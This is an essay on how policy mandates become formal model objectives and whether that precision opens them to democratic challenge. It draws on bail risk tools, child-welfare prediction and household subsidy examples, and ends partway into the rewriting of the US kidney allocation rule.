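# Do formal models open policy to public debate? Specifying objectives and the democratic contestation of algorithms

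## How a policy goal becomes a formula

Public bodies and companies use formal models to make or guide decisions about people, such as which patient gets a donated kidney or which family a social worker visits. A formal model describes a problem in numbers and explicit rules, precisely enough for a computer to use. Some are short tables of points that a clerk could add up by hand, while others are statistical models that a computer fits to many thousands of old records. Before either kind is applied to new cases, someone has to state what the system will measure and what counts as a better result. Some scholars hope that stating these choices plainly will make them easier for the public to dispute.

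Laws and mission statements rarely define their goals precisely enough to put into a formula. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, give two typical examples. Social workers must act in the "best interests of the child", and an employer wants the "most qualified applicant". Neither phrase specifies how to choose between two children or two applicants. This vagueness leaves a social worker free to consider facts that no drafter foresaw, and it lets a legislature pass a law when no majority could agree on anything more specific. But it also leaves the hard choices to people whom few outsiders can watch, and whose biases can then influence the decisions.

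### Standards and rules

Lawyers call a mandate of this kind a standard, meaning a broad command, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", that someone applies with judgement, case by case. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour", is precise, and its author settles the content in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference as one of timing and cost. Settling the content in advance makes a rule more expensive to write. Under a standard, however, drivers have to guess what it will mean and judges have to work it out afterwards, and those costs recur in every case. So a rule tends to cost less overall where the same question comes up thousands of times, which is also where a computer is most useful.

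A rule can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. If an employer replaces "most qualified" with "at least five years' experience", the rule lets in people who did the job badly for five years and shuts out the gifted applicant with four. A more detailed rule can reduce both errors. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes between how finely a law separates cases and when someone supplies the detail. A hiring model with two hundred inputs is far more detailed than the five-year requirement, but it is still a rule, because its makers decided how to combine the inputs before anyone applied.

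Formalising a decision therefore moves it from a standard towards a rule. As Abebe and colleagues put it, the applicant whom a model ranks first is the one who comes out ahead on particular numbers and particular rules, and those rest on somebody's judgement about how to define and measure good work. If a manager can still overrule the ranking, some of the old standard remains alongside the new rule.

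### What to predict and what to measure

The child-protection mandate is to serve a child's "best interests", which include safety but also schooling, health and ties to parents and siblings. When a hotline receives a call about a child, a worker has to decide whether to send an investigator. A predictive model needs a specific outcome to forecast, called the target, so its designers pick one part of the mandate, such as the risk of harm. Their choice determines which parts of the mandate the model leaves out.

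Harm to children mostly happens out of sight, and agency records do not capture it directly, so designers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) use whether somebody refers the child to the hotline again within six months. Someone has to make that second call, so the proxy may also reflect how closely teachers and neighbours watch a family. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* lists similar substitutions in other fields, including graduation for academic success and hospital readmission for quality of care.

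Choosing a proxy involves judging for whom a poor fit is tolerable. One widely used American health-care algorithm predicted spending as a proxy for medical need, and its predictions of spending were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But spending tracked need differently in the two groups, and Zhang and Coston recount that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking only the accuracy of the predictions would not have revealed this.

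In bail decisions, the problem is how broadly designers define the outcome a tool predicts. A judge may lawfully consider whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone before trial. Many risk tools predict something broader, such as whether the defendant will miss any court appointment, and people miss appointments because a bus did not come or a letter was confusing. Abebe and colleagues argue that a tool that does not separate these absences from flight or violence exaggerates the danger a defendant poses.

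Convenience shapes these choices as much as principle does. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena, Chancellor and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they build a target from a fuzzy concept. The data scientists wanted a valid target, but also one that was simple, cheap, portable to other settings and easy to predict. When a target failed on one of these criteria, they sometimes replaced it. They may therefore choose a target because a model predicts it well, which is a poor reason to think that it matters most.

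Designers also choose the inputs, the facts about each case that the model may use. In doing so, they judge what is fair to count for or against a person, and where to look for the cause of a problem. If every input to a hiring model describes one applicant in isolation, the model can't take into account that a slightly weaker candidate would make the whole team better. Because existing data costs less than new data, designers often start from what an agency already stores.

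### What to maximise, and within what limits

To turn a forecast into a decision, a system needs an objective, the quantity its designers build it to maximise or minimise. Organisations often have none in usable form. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that an employer may name profit as its aim and never calculate what each hire adds to it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes one way to turn a loose goal into a usable objective for an AI system. Designers list everything the task should achieve, ask why each item matters, and repeat until they reach aims that matter for their own sake. They look for measurable variables only after they have identified these aims.

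The formula gives no weight to anything left off the list. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. Nobody reading the formula could tell whether its author forgot about the workers or left them out on purpose. Pursuing a single good objective also fails. If safety were a car's only objective, the best car would be one that was never driven.

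Most objectives combine several goals, and each goal needs a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others in a score. If a hiring score gives punctuality a weight of 2 and sales a weight of 1, one extra point for punctuality makes up for two lost points in sales. People who agree that both matter may still disagree sharply about this trade-off.

Designers can instead write a value in as a constraint, a limit that every solution must meet. This guarantees the value up to the limit but gives no credit for going beyond it. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. For example, a developer who seeks profit and must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will build that minimum and no more. They also show that much depends on which value is the objective and which is the constraint. A city might let private bus companies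 maximise profit, provided they serve poor neighbourhoods to some agreed level. Or it might run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements include access and money, but poor neighbourhoods could end up with very different services.

The last number is the threshold, the score at which the agency acts differently, for example by opening an investigation. Where to set it depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Suppose an agency thinks that failing to investigate a child in danger is four times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. If the child's risk is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 4*p* and investigating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so investigating is better once the risk exceeds 20%. An agency that put the ratio at nine to one would act at 10%. This calculation assumes that the score is a trustworthy probability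 and that investigating has no downside when the child is in danger. Even if both assumptions hold, no amount of data can determine the ratio.

### Three households and fifty dollars

Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, studied a problem in which the choice of objective does nearly all the work. A planner has a fixed budget to protect households from financial shocks such as a medical bill or a late paycheck. Each household has a steady net income, meaning what remains after ordinary expenses, and shocks arrive at random and eat into its reserves. The household falls into hardship if its reserves ever drop below zero. For one that starts with no savings, and whose income exceeds its average shocks, the risk of this ever happening has a simple form:

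risk = (shocks per month × average size of a shock) ÷ monthly net income

The planner could try to minimise the expected number of households that fall into hardship, which the paper calls the min-sum objective. Or the planner could try to minimise the risk of the household most likely to fall, the min-max objective. Both could be described as "preventing hardship". The three households below and their figures are invented. The planner has $50 a month to give.

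| Household | Net income per month | Average shocks per month | Risk now | Risk with an extra $50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $1,000 | $600 (0.5 × $1,200) | 60% | 57.1% |
| Birch | $500 | $250 (0.25 × $1,000) | 50% | 45.5% |
| Cedar | $200 | $80 (0.2 × $400) | 40% | 32% |

Under min-max, the money goes to Ash, which has the highest risk at 60%. Ash would receive every dollar until its risk fell to Birch's 50%, which takes $200. Birch would get a share only after that. The order of priority is Ash, Birch, Cedar.

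Under min-sum, the planner adds up the risks. At the start they total 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.40, or 1.50 households expected to fall into hardship. Giving the $50 to Ash lowers the total to about 1.47, giving it to Birch lowers it to about 1.45, and giving it to Cedar lowers it to 1.42, so Cedar should get the money. The general formula ranks households by weight × risk ÷ income, which measures how much good the first extra dollar does. With equal weights, that gives 0.0020 for Cedar, 0.0010 for Birch and 0.0006 for Ash, which reverses the earlier order.

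Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg prove that such complete reversals can occur, though they need not. With equal weights, a reversal requires the households at greater risk to have higher incomes. Ash fits this description because its shocks are so large that it is at greater risk despite its higher income. When the poorest households are also at greatest risk, the two objectives agree.

The other choices also affect which household comes first. In the min-sum formula, a weight represents the social cost of one household's ruin. If the planner gives Ash's ruin four times the weight of anyone else's, perhaps because several children live there, Ash's priority rises to 0.0024 and it moves back to the front. A constraint excluding households with more than $800 a month would remove Ash, and min-max applied to the remaining two would start with Birch. The definition of "worst-off" is also a choice.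 In this model it means the household most likely to run out of money, but many people would say it is the one living on $200 a month.

### Weights set by hand and weights learned from data

The planner in this example sets the weights by hand, and could defend or change each one. For many other models, developers give a computer past cases with known outcomes, and a fitting procedure searches for the weights that produce the smallest forecast errors. The resulting model can be too complex to describe briefly.

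A learned weight reflects how much a factor helped to predict an outcome in past records. A child-welfare model may give earlier referrals a large weight because they helped to forecast later referrals, even if nobody decided that they ought to count so heavily. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* takes an approach between learning weights from records and choosing them directly. It fits weights to preferences that people state. A range of weights will match those answers, so somebody still has to choose among them or ask more questions.

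People still make most of the other choices around a learned model. They choose the target and its proxy, the candidate inputs, the threshold, and what happens to a person who crosses it. They also decide how to measure error, and Laufer and colleagues note that developers sometimes use whichever measure is easiest to compute.

Developers also choose which records a model learns from, and this choice can change the target without anyone noticing. A hotline worker needs to know how much danger a child faces if nobody investigates. Old records mix children whom the agency left alone with children whom it investigated and perhaps helped. A model trained on all of them will give low risk scores to some children who were safe only because they got help. One remedy is to train only on children who were not investigated. That works if, among children with similar records, workers' past decisions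 were unrelated to any danger the records don't show, which is a large assumption about how hotline workers think.

Analysts now hand some of this work to large language models. Zhang and Coston asked eleven of them to write code for such predictions. When the prompt gave only a general description of the task and the data, the newest models, available in September 2026, chose the right target in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses, compared with 78% in a job-training example. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the model mentioned the problem but did not fix it. The same models chose the right target almost every time when the prompt explained in ordinary language how past decisions affect outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions.

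The person responsible for that choice may not really be the one making it. In a randomised trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) had 50 professional analysts use an AI agent to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. One choice, according to Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent, both of which are defensible. A coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour. Across four such analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half of them later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

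## The argument that precision invites public challenge, and its critics

Even the professional analysts in the farming trial mostly accepted an AI agent's choices, and members of the public have less training and tend to get involved later. Abebe and colleagues nevertheless argue that such choices can give ordinary people something definite to object to, which a vague mandate does not.

### From explicit choices to open dispute

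Abebe and colleagues see political potential in a quality that critics often complain about, which is that algorithms calculate coldly, without regard for the history and context of the cases they process. Their argument has three premises. The first is that a computer needs explicit inputs, objectives, constraints and assumptions, so somebody has to settle what a phrase like "best interests of the child" leaves open. The second is that other people can see a choice once it is explicit. A social worker's sense of which family seems dangerous exists only in her head, whereas the target and threshold of a risk model are recorded in a file. The third is that people can contest what they can see. If all three hold, the need to specify a general aim may give a community "touchpoints for democratic deliberation".

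Abebe and colleagues hedge this conclusion with "may" and "in the best case", and they need to, because every step can fail. People outside the agency won't see a threshold written in its code unless the agency publishes it. Even then, the people it affects may not understand it, and those who do may have no hearing, vote or lawsuit through which to change it. Abebe and colleagues claim only that formalising creates an opportunity, and accept that it does not guarantee an open or inclusive process.

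The argument's second step seems to fail for complex learned models. Abebe and colleagues answer that a parent who could not follow a line of the code can still question the choices that people made around it. This answer is convincing for the target and the threshold, but less so for learned weights, because a parent would need to see the weights to argue that earlier referrals count too heavily.

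The idea appeared earlier in *A Guide to Solving Social Problems with Machine Learning*, which Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan published in the Harvard Business Review in 2016. The 2020 paper, which Kleinberg co-wrote, cites the article for the thought that people may confront the values in an algorithm because its makers had to specify them. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compare algorithms with human decision-makers. People decide in such ambiguous ways that a court often cannot tell whether anyone discriminated. An algorithm may be mathematically opaque and still leave better evidence, because investigators can examine the whole process that produced the decision. They add that this benefit depends on the right legal requirements.

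That argument is strongest in court, where a judge can order a company to hand over its files and both sides can hire experts to read them. Residents at a public meeting have neither of these powers. Human decisions can also be scrutinised precisely. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a measure of "unjustified" disparity that covers decisions by people as well as by algorithms. It would flag hiring that favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the employer intended. An employer with good enough records could therefore face a precise challenge without using a model. The measure also depends on which differences between applicants count as qualifications, and people can dispute that choice.

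### Missed appointments at the bail hearing

The main example in the 2020 paper is the pretrial risk tool, which many American courts use when deciding whether to release an accused person before trial. Developers usually learn the tool's weights from past cases. In many tools the target is rearrest within two years, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* notes. If developers choose a different target, the same procedure can give the same people different scores.

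The 2020 paper objects to tools that count every missed appointment, although the legal standard concerns flight and violence. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with the same score, 30 will miss an appointment, 27 because they have no transport or mistake the date and three because they flee. A judge who reads the score as a 30% risk of flight overstates that risk tenfold. The two problems also need different remedies. A text message or a bus pass could help many of the 27, while detention would jail all 100 to prevent three from fleeing.

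People can follow this objection without knowing statistics, and many raised it along with others. When Abebe and colleagues wrote, more than a hundred civil rights organisations either opposed the tools in their existing form or had serious concerns about them. Some activists who objected also tried to give courts new kinds of data, such as measurable evidence of an accused person's support in the community. The dispute was changing the tools and leading people to ask whether courts should use them at all. So a formal target can become an object of political conflict. It is less clear whether a community deliberated, since the objectors were mostly organised groups and technical experts, and courts were already using the tools.

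Arrest rates differ between racial groups, so a model that forecasts arrests may exaggerate the danger from groups that already suffer most from policing. A better target would still leave a dispute about errors, because researchers have proved a limit that no redesign can remove. A score is calibrated if, in every group, about 60% of people with a 60% score miss court, and likewise for other scores. When two groups miss court at different rates, calibrated scores will wrongly label their members as high-risk or low-risk at different rates, unless the predictions are perfect. The figures below are invented.

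| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50, of whom 30 miss court | 20, of whom 12 miss court |
| Labelled low-risk | 50, of whom 5 miss court | 80, of whom 8 miss court |
| Share of those who attend whom the tool labelled high-risk | 20 of 65 (31%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Share of those who miss court whom the tool labelled low-risk | 5 of 35 (14%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

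In both groups, 60% of the people with a high-risk label miss court, as do 10% of those with a low-risk label. Yet a person who would have turned up is three times as likely to be labelled high-risk in Group A as in the other group. Designers could reduce that gap by setting a different threshold for each group, but then the same label would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups. Abebe and colleagues note that the limit also applies to human judgement. A judge who works by instinct also trades one kind of fairness against the other, and probably never says so. Here the formal work exposed a hidden choice, but it gave no reason to prefer either option.

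### How rules are made and what they say

A procedural rule, such as a duty to publish a formula or hold a hearing, governs how an authority makes decisions. A substantive rule settles what the decision must be, such as which patient comes first or how large a racial gap the law allows. Transparency, accountability and participation are procedural. A court could satisfy all three and still have to decide whether a missed bus should count against a defendant. Abebe and colleagues think advocates mostly know this and demand openness because they hope to change the result.

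In one way the distinction favours formal models, because targets, weights and thresholds are part of a policy's substance. Raising a child-welfare threshold from 10% to 20% changes which families an investigator visits, while winning a right to comment on the threshold does not yet change anything. People who argue about a formula can therefore address the decision more directly than people who argue for openness in general.

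But a touchpoint for deliberation is only an occasion to argue, so it is procedural too. In the household-subsidy example, two defensible objectives can rank families in opposite orders, and the mathematical proof of this doesn't help anyone choose between them. A city could publish both formulas, hold ten meetings and still keep the one it wanted at the start. A small committee could also pick a fair weight in private. More precision can't settle whether that committee is acceptable. People who judge a policy by its results have some reason to accept it, while people who believe that those affected have a right to decide will object even if they like the weight.

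### Laws that pass because they are vague

Legislators who disagree about a precise standard can often agree on a vague one. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) writes that many of the large American regulatory agencies exist only because lawmakers agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left the details to others. Each lawmaker could vote for the phrase with a different idea of what it required. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that people agree on something without agreeing on the theory behind it or on everything that follows from it. Some lawmakers who voted for "feasible" regulation might have rejected a bill that stated how many dollars a factory must spend to prevent one death.

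On this view, a demand for precision can wreck a workable law, and some disagreements do less harm when nobody forces them into the open. Sunstein, writing mainly about judges, thinks people show one another respect when they leave first principles alone unless a case requires them. The losers also lose less, because they lose only one decision and no official has told them that their deepest convictions are wrong. It is harder for them to see a loss that way when a published weight counts a patient's age twice as much as the years she has waited.

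Sunstein's own account contains part of the reply. A vague phrase postpones the dispute, and the people who later decide what "feasible" means often took no part in the original bargain. By the time an agency builds a model, the compromise has already served its purpose in the legislature. Officials have to decide what the phrase means with or without a model, and a model at least leaves a record of how they did it.

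Vague wording is also only one way to agree without a shared theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. His earlier work concentrated on particulars. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) says that participants in a legal dispute who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. Two people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a theory of punishment, and people with opposite views of criminal justice might agree that missing a bus does not count as flight.

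His best illustration, however, creates a new difficulty for Abebe and colleagues. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Stephen Breyer, one of its members, explained that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

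The commission reached precise rules by avoiding the argument about values. Sunstein concedes that it may have carried over ignorance or prejudice from the past. A model that developers fit to old records can carry over the same faults. An agency could publish every one of the model's exact weights, though perhaps nobody has ever defended them. People who want to challenge a rule need the reasons for it as well as the numbers, and formalising supplies only the numbers. Sunstein later co-wrote the 2019 paper in praise of specificity, which is compatible with his earlier position only because the paper makes the benefits depend on legal safeguards.

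### What a formula leaves out of the discussion

Once someone proposes a formula, people tend to discuss the formula itself. Two well-known papers develop this worry, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019) and *Algorithmic Realism* by Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen (2020). Fish and Stark (2021) discuss both in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*. Selbst and colleagues describe several "traps". Designers may define a problem too narrowly, for instance by modelling the defendant's risk but not how judges respond to a score. They may reuse a model in a setting it wasn't designed for. Or they may treat a mathematical definition of fairness as capturing everything that philosophers, lawyers and ordinary people mean by the word.

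Green and Viljoen argue that computer scientists tend to recognise only considerations they can express in the language of algorithms, such as efficiency and accuracy. Whatever a model holds fixed then starts to look like a fact of nature, though much of it is political. For example, pretrial tools score defendants, but no tool scores the courts that send them confusing letters. Abebe and colleagues share this concern and quote the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1979 that evaluators should assess policies for helping welfare recipients, not the recipients themselves.

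Data makes the narrowing worse because some values are hard to quantify, and a model built from an agency's existing records tends to leave them out. For people who care most about those values, the decision to use a model at all is controversial, even before anyone has picked a target. Abebe and colleagues suggest that researchers can help by showing what is wrong with existing records, such as police arrests or official findings of disability, and how much it would cost to collect better data. Better data would improve the model's inputs but would not help with a value that nobody can measure.

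Critics can also weaken their own case by focusing on how well a system works. Opponents of security cameras once argued that the cameras did not work, and the criminologist Kevin Haggerty observed in 2009 that this argument encouraged ever more capable systems. It also left the critics with little to say against cameras that worked perfectly. The writer Nabil Hassein avoided this problem with facial recognition by distinguishing a campaign to make the software equally accurate for every race from a campaign to restrict police use of it, however accurate it became.

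Formal work has also widened the debate in some cases. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement once planned to have an algorithm judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars replied that no computational method could reliably assess this, and the agency later dropped the plan. Los Angeles ranks homeless people for a limited supply of housing. Abebe and colleagues report that the city's 2016 homelessness strategy drew on this system, and that more money for low-income housing followed. This is weak evidence that the ranking led to the funding. Still, officials who rank people for too few homes will almost certainly learn how many will go without.

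Designers can respond by adding the missing social considerations to the model. Green and Viljoen accept that this sometimes helps but deny that it fully solves the problem. Fish and Stark add that a bigger model is not always better, because even interactions between two people are hard to model. A successful challenge to what a model includes or leaves out therefore usually has to come from outside the model. In the visa case, it came from experts whose opinion of the technology was hard to dismiss.

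### Choices made in a private office

Abebe and colleagues see an opportunity for public challenge in the work of turning a goal into a formula. One of them, Solon Barocas, had already co-written a detailed and discouraging study of that work, *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas 2019). One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist inside a large American company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. Their main case is a subsidiary that collects details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers.

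The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant, and settled on whether a particular dealer could finance the person. The data scientists needed records of past dealer decisions to predict that, but few dealers shared them. Credit scores seemed the best alternative, but the law barred the company from obtaining exact scores without the person's consent. It had only rough ranges, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of its leads, and different suppliers used different ranges. Then business analysts recalled from market research and word of mouth that people with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

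The team had replaced quality with the chance of getting a loan, then with a dealer's decision, then with a credit score, and finally with whether that score fell above or below a cutoff. The team had a practical reason for each step, and nobody openly debated the ethics of any of them. The model performed barely better than chance. The team considered buying better data, decided against it, and halted the project two months later.

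These substitutions mattered to borrowers. Under the dealer-matching version, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the system would have catered to dealers' past prejudices. Under the credit-score version, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, though dealers might have considered some people they would once have turned away. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. A community could discuss which one to prefer, but no borrower ever heard that the question had come up.

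A private car-loan business is an imperfect guide to government, because a public agency may have to publish documents and hold hearings. But the timing problem probably applies to government too. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier warning that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and rarely revisit them. A touchpoint may last for one meeting, and by the time there is a working system to show the public, the choice looks like a technical detail.

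The best reply comes from Passi and Barocas themselves, who treat problem formulation as a place to intervene. If early decisions have large effects later, a little early scrutiny could do a lot of good. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) follows this suggestion by treating formulation as a distinct stage of a project that needs its own examination. It points to two standards from social science, validity (whether a measure captures the intended concept) and reliability (whether it does so consistently). An internal review using these standards might have stopped the team at "above 500". But experts would still have conducted that review, and the public would need some further right to see it.

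### Values as hypotheses

Most contributors to this debate assume that people have values first and then either write them into a model or fail to, but Fish and Stark doubt this. They draw on the design theorists JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, who criticise identifying a value and then applying it, as if the meaning of "fairness" were fixed before anyone used it. These theorists treat a value as closer to a hypothesis. A court might begin with the idea that fairness means equal error rates for every group, work out what would follow for actual defendants, and revise the idea if the results look wrong. If the court consulted residents only once, at the start, they would have to choose a definition before they could know what it would mean in practice.

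Fish and Stark propose four "reflexive values" to guide designers through this process, where "reflexive" means that designers keep examining their own part in what they make. Value fidelity means that a model represents a value as people understand it in that setting, so designers should not apply a definition of fairness from lending to bail without examining it. Accuracy applies to the data, the proxies and the assumptions about how the world works, as well as to the final predictions. Value legibility requires designers to include every effect that matters morally, or to deal with it some other way if they cannot model it. If a defendant loses her job because of a week in jail and the model omits that loss, the court still has to take account of it. Value contestation means that designers treat their moral assumptions as open to dispute and recognise that they are parties to the dispute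 themselves.

In some respects this helps the case for precision. People can test a definite hypothesis more easily than a vague one, and Fish and Stark cite Abebe and colleagues with approval in explaining value legibility. Fish and Stark also warn that a designer can always redefine fairness as whatever the finished system does. Writing down the goal before work begins makes that harder. They advise the team not to go ahead if the stated goal plainly conflicts with the available means.

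Fish and Stark's approach has trouble with the decision about whether to build a system at all, which they consider perhaps the most critical one. Designers should consider a system's consequences before building it, but they often cannot know those consequences until they have built it. A small trial would tell them more, at some risk to the people in it. Fish and Stark write mainly for designers, and they say that their method still needs pilot projects. When the people affected disagree with one another, Fish and Stark fall back on ordinary politics. Constant revision also makes public challenge harder, because a formula that changes every few months is hard for anyone outside the team to follow.

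### Five questions for the cases

The argument and its critics suggest five questions to ask about any real system. The list is a working test for the cases that follow, and no author discussed above proposed it. A system can pass on some questions and fail on others.

1. Was the choice visible in time? The car-loan team redefined a good lead within a few months while nobody outside was watching. If an agency publishes a formula only after it has bought the system and trained its staff, objectors must persuade it to undo work as well as to change its mind.
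2. Could lay people understand it? Most people can see at once why a missed bus is not flight. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates takes a table and some patience, and somebody has to prepare the table.
3. Could they compare alternatives? A weight of 0.3 means little on its own. People can judge it better if they see who would move up and who would move down under a different weight.
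4. Could someone with authority change it? In a consultation, officials ask for views and keep the decision. What matters is whether a board, a court, a legislature or the public itself could alter the rule, and whether any of them did.
5. Could the challenge reach the purpose of the system, or its use at all? Defendants who may discuss only which missed appointments should count have no way to argue that the court should send reminders and do without the score.

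## Rewriting the United States kidney allocation rule, 2003 to 2014

Supporters of public involvement in algorithms often cite the rule that decides who receives a kidney from a deceased donor in the United States. Its makers took about ten years to replace it, publishing their formulas and forecasts along the way, and patients could object before anything took effect. David G. Robinson, a researcher trained in law, told the story in his 2022 book, *Voices in the Code*. In *Databite No. 140*, a talk at the research institute Data & Society, he explained that the rule is a matching process, although people often call it a waiting list. Each time a kidney becomes available, software ranks the compatible patients by medical, logistical and moral factors. When he spoke, more than 100,000 people were waiting and the software was placing about 15,000 kidneys a year.

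### Who writes the rule

The law behind the rule is a typical standard. In 1984 Congress called for a national network to match organs and patients by computer, using "established medical criteria" on which the public could comment. In 2000 federal regulations added that allocation must be "equitable" and must seek "the best use of donated organs". These two aims conflict whenever a 30-year-old would gain more years from a kidney than a 60-year-old who has waited longer. Medicine cannot settle the conflict because many more people could benefit from each kidney than can receive it, a point Robinson made in the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*.

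The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) turns these phrases into a detailed rule. Throughout the kidney debate, a non-profit called the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the network under a federal contract. A kidney committee drafts each change, publishes it for comment, considers the replies and sends a final version to the board. The bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. These members can vote, but the others can outvote them. A separate non-profit, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), studies the results and simulates proposed changes, so the body that operates the rule does not evaluate its own work. SRTR's *SRC Minutes* (2024) record a later handover from the UNOS board to a new one.

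By 2003 the rule gave priority mainly to patients who had waited longest. Kidneys that could have lasted decades often went to older patients, who died while the kidneys still worked. Younger patients received kidneys that soon wore out, and these patients then returned to the list for another. That year the board ordered a full review.

### Life years from transplant

The committee's first idea was to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most life from it. It named the measure life years from transplant, or LYFT, and set out the calculation in OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008):

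LYFT = expected years of life with this kidney − expected years of life on dialysis

The committee's example is a 55-year-old with diabetes who could expect 7.6 years after a transplant and 4.0 years on dialysis, which gives a score of 3.6. The full formula counts each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year because patients report a lower quality of life during that time. If the new kidney worked for all 7.6 years, the dialysis figure would fall to 3.2 and the score would rise to 4.4.

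Analysts estimated the expected years from the records of past patients, using facts such as age, diabetes and body mass index. The committee left out race, sex and insurance status. It also had to decide how far ahead to look, a seemingly technical choice that shifted priority between groups of patients. When it tried horizons of 10 to 30 years, the shorter ones favoured patients who were likely to die soon on dialysis, and the longer ones favoured patients with many years ahead of them. The committee decided against any cut-off, reasoning that recipients live a relatively long time.

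The committee presented LYFT at a public forum in a Dallas hotel on 8 February 2007. A blog post from that month, *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007), reported about 200 people in the room and 150 more online or by phone. Under the plan, LYFT would rank adults for kidneys of standard quality, while less durable kidneys would still go to whoever had waited longest. SRTR had simulated the results and charted recipients by age. In a panel discussion also titled *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), Robinson said that people in their twenties would receive 23% of kidneys instead of 7%. The share for people over 50 would roughly halve.

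After lunch Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, became the first speaker who was neither a physician nor a PhD. Grawe had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, and was close to needing dialysis. He had run marathons and looked after himself for decades. He argued that the proposal would give him a worse chance of a transplant because he had put off kidney failure for so long. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

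Other patients made similar objections. Jack Fassnacht, a 51-year-old lawyer with the same disease, disliked the suggestion that a life in its thirties "has more value than the life of a 50-something", according to Medical Xpress' *Kidney recipients could be picked by age* (2007). The blog post answered that the formula values every added year of adult life equally and favours the young only because they are more likely to live those years. That is correct, but it does not refute Fassnacht, because he wanted equal treatment for people rather than for years of life. Not all patients shared his view, however, and a 70-year-old with failing kidneys commented under the post that someone younger should go first.

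Robinson reports that the pure version of LYFT died after this meeting. The committee's own account broadly agrees, citing the large drop in transplants for older people and patients' wish for some way to move up the list over time. But it kept LYFT as one part of a new score, which it published in September 2008:

score = 0.8 × (1 − *D*) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × *D*) × years on dialysis + 0.04 × *S*

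*D* runs from 0 for the kidneys likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. *S* is the percentage of donors whose tissue is incompatible with the patient's immune system. For example, a younger patient might have a LYFT of 8 and one year on dialysis, and an older one a LYFT of 3.6 and six years on dialysis, both with *S* at zero. The younger patient scores higher for the best kidney, by 6.6 to 4.1. If their LYFT figures stay the same for a middling kidney, with *D* at 0.5, the older patient scores higher, by 5.0 to 3.8.

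Dialysis time always counts for at least a fifth in this formula. The committee set this minimum because it feared that patients with very high LYFT scores would stop looking for a living donor if they could get a deceased donor's kidney at once. Nobody could have learned this reason from the formula alone, and a reader might take the minimum for a guarantee to people who have waited.

In the simulation, the compromise still moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. The share for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the share for those aged 50 to 64 fell from 37.8% to 29.5%. Black patients' share rose from 32.5% to 37.7%. Surgeons were unconvinced, and Freeman, Matas and colleagues reported in *Moving kidney allocation forward* that there was no clear agreement on using LYFT.

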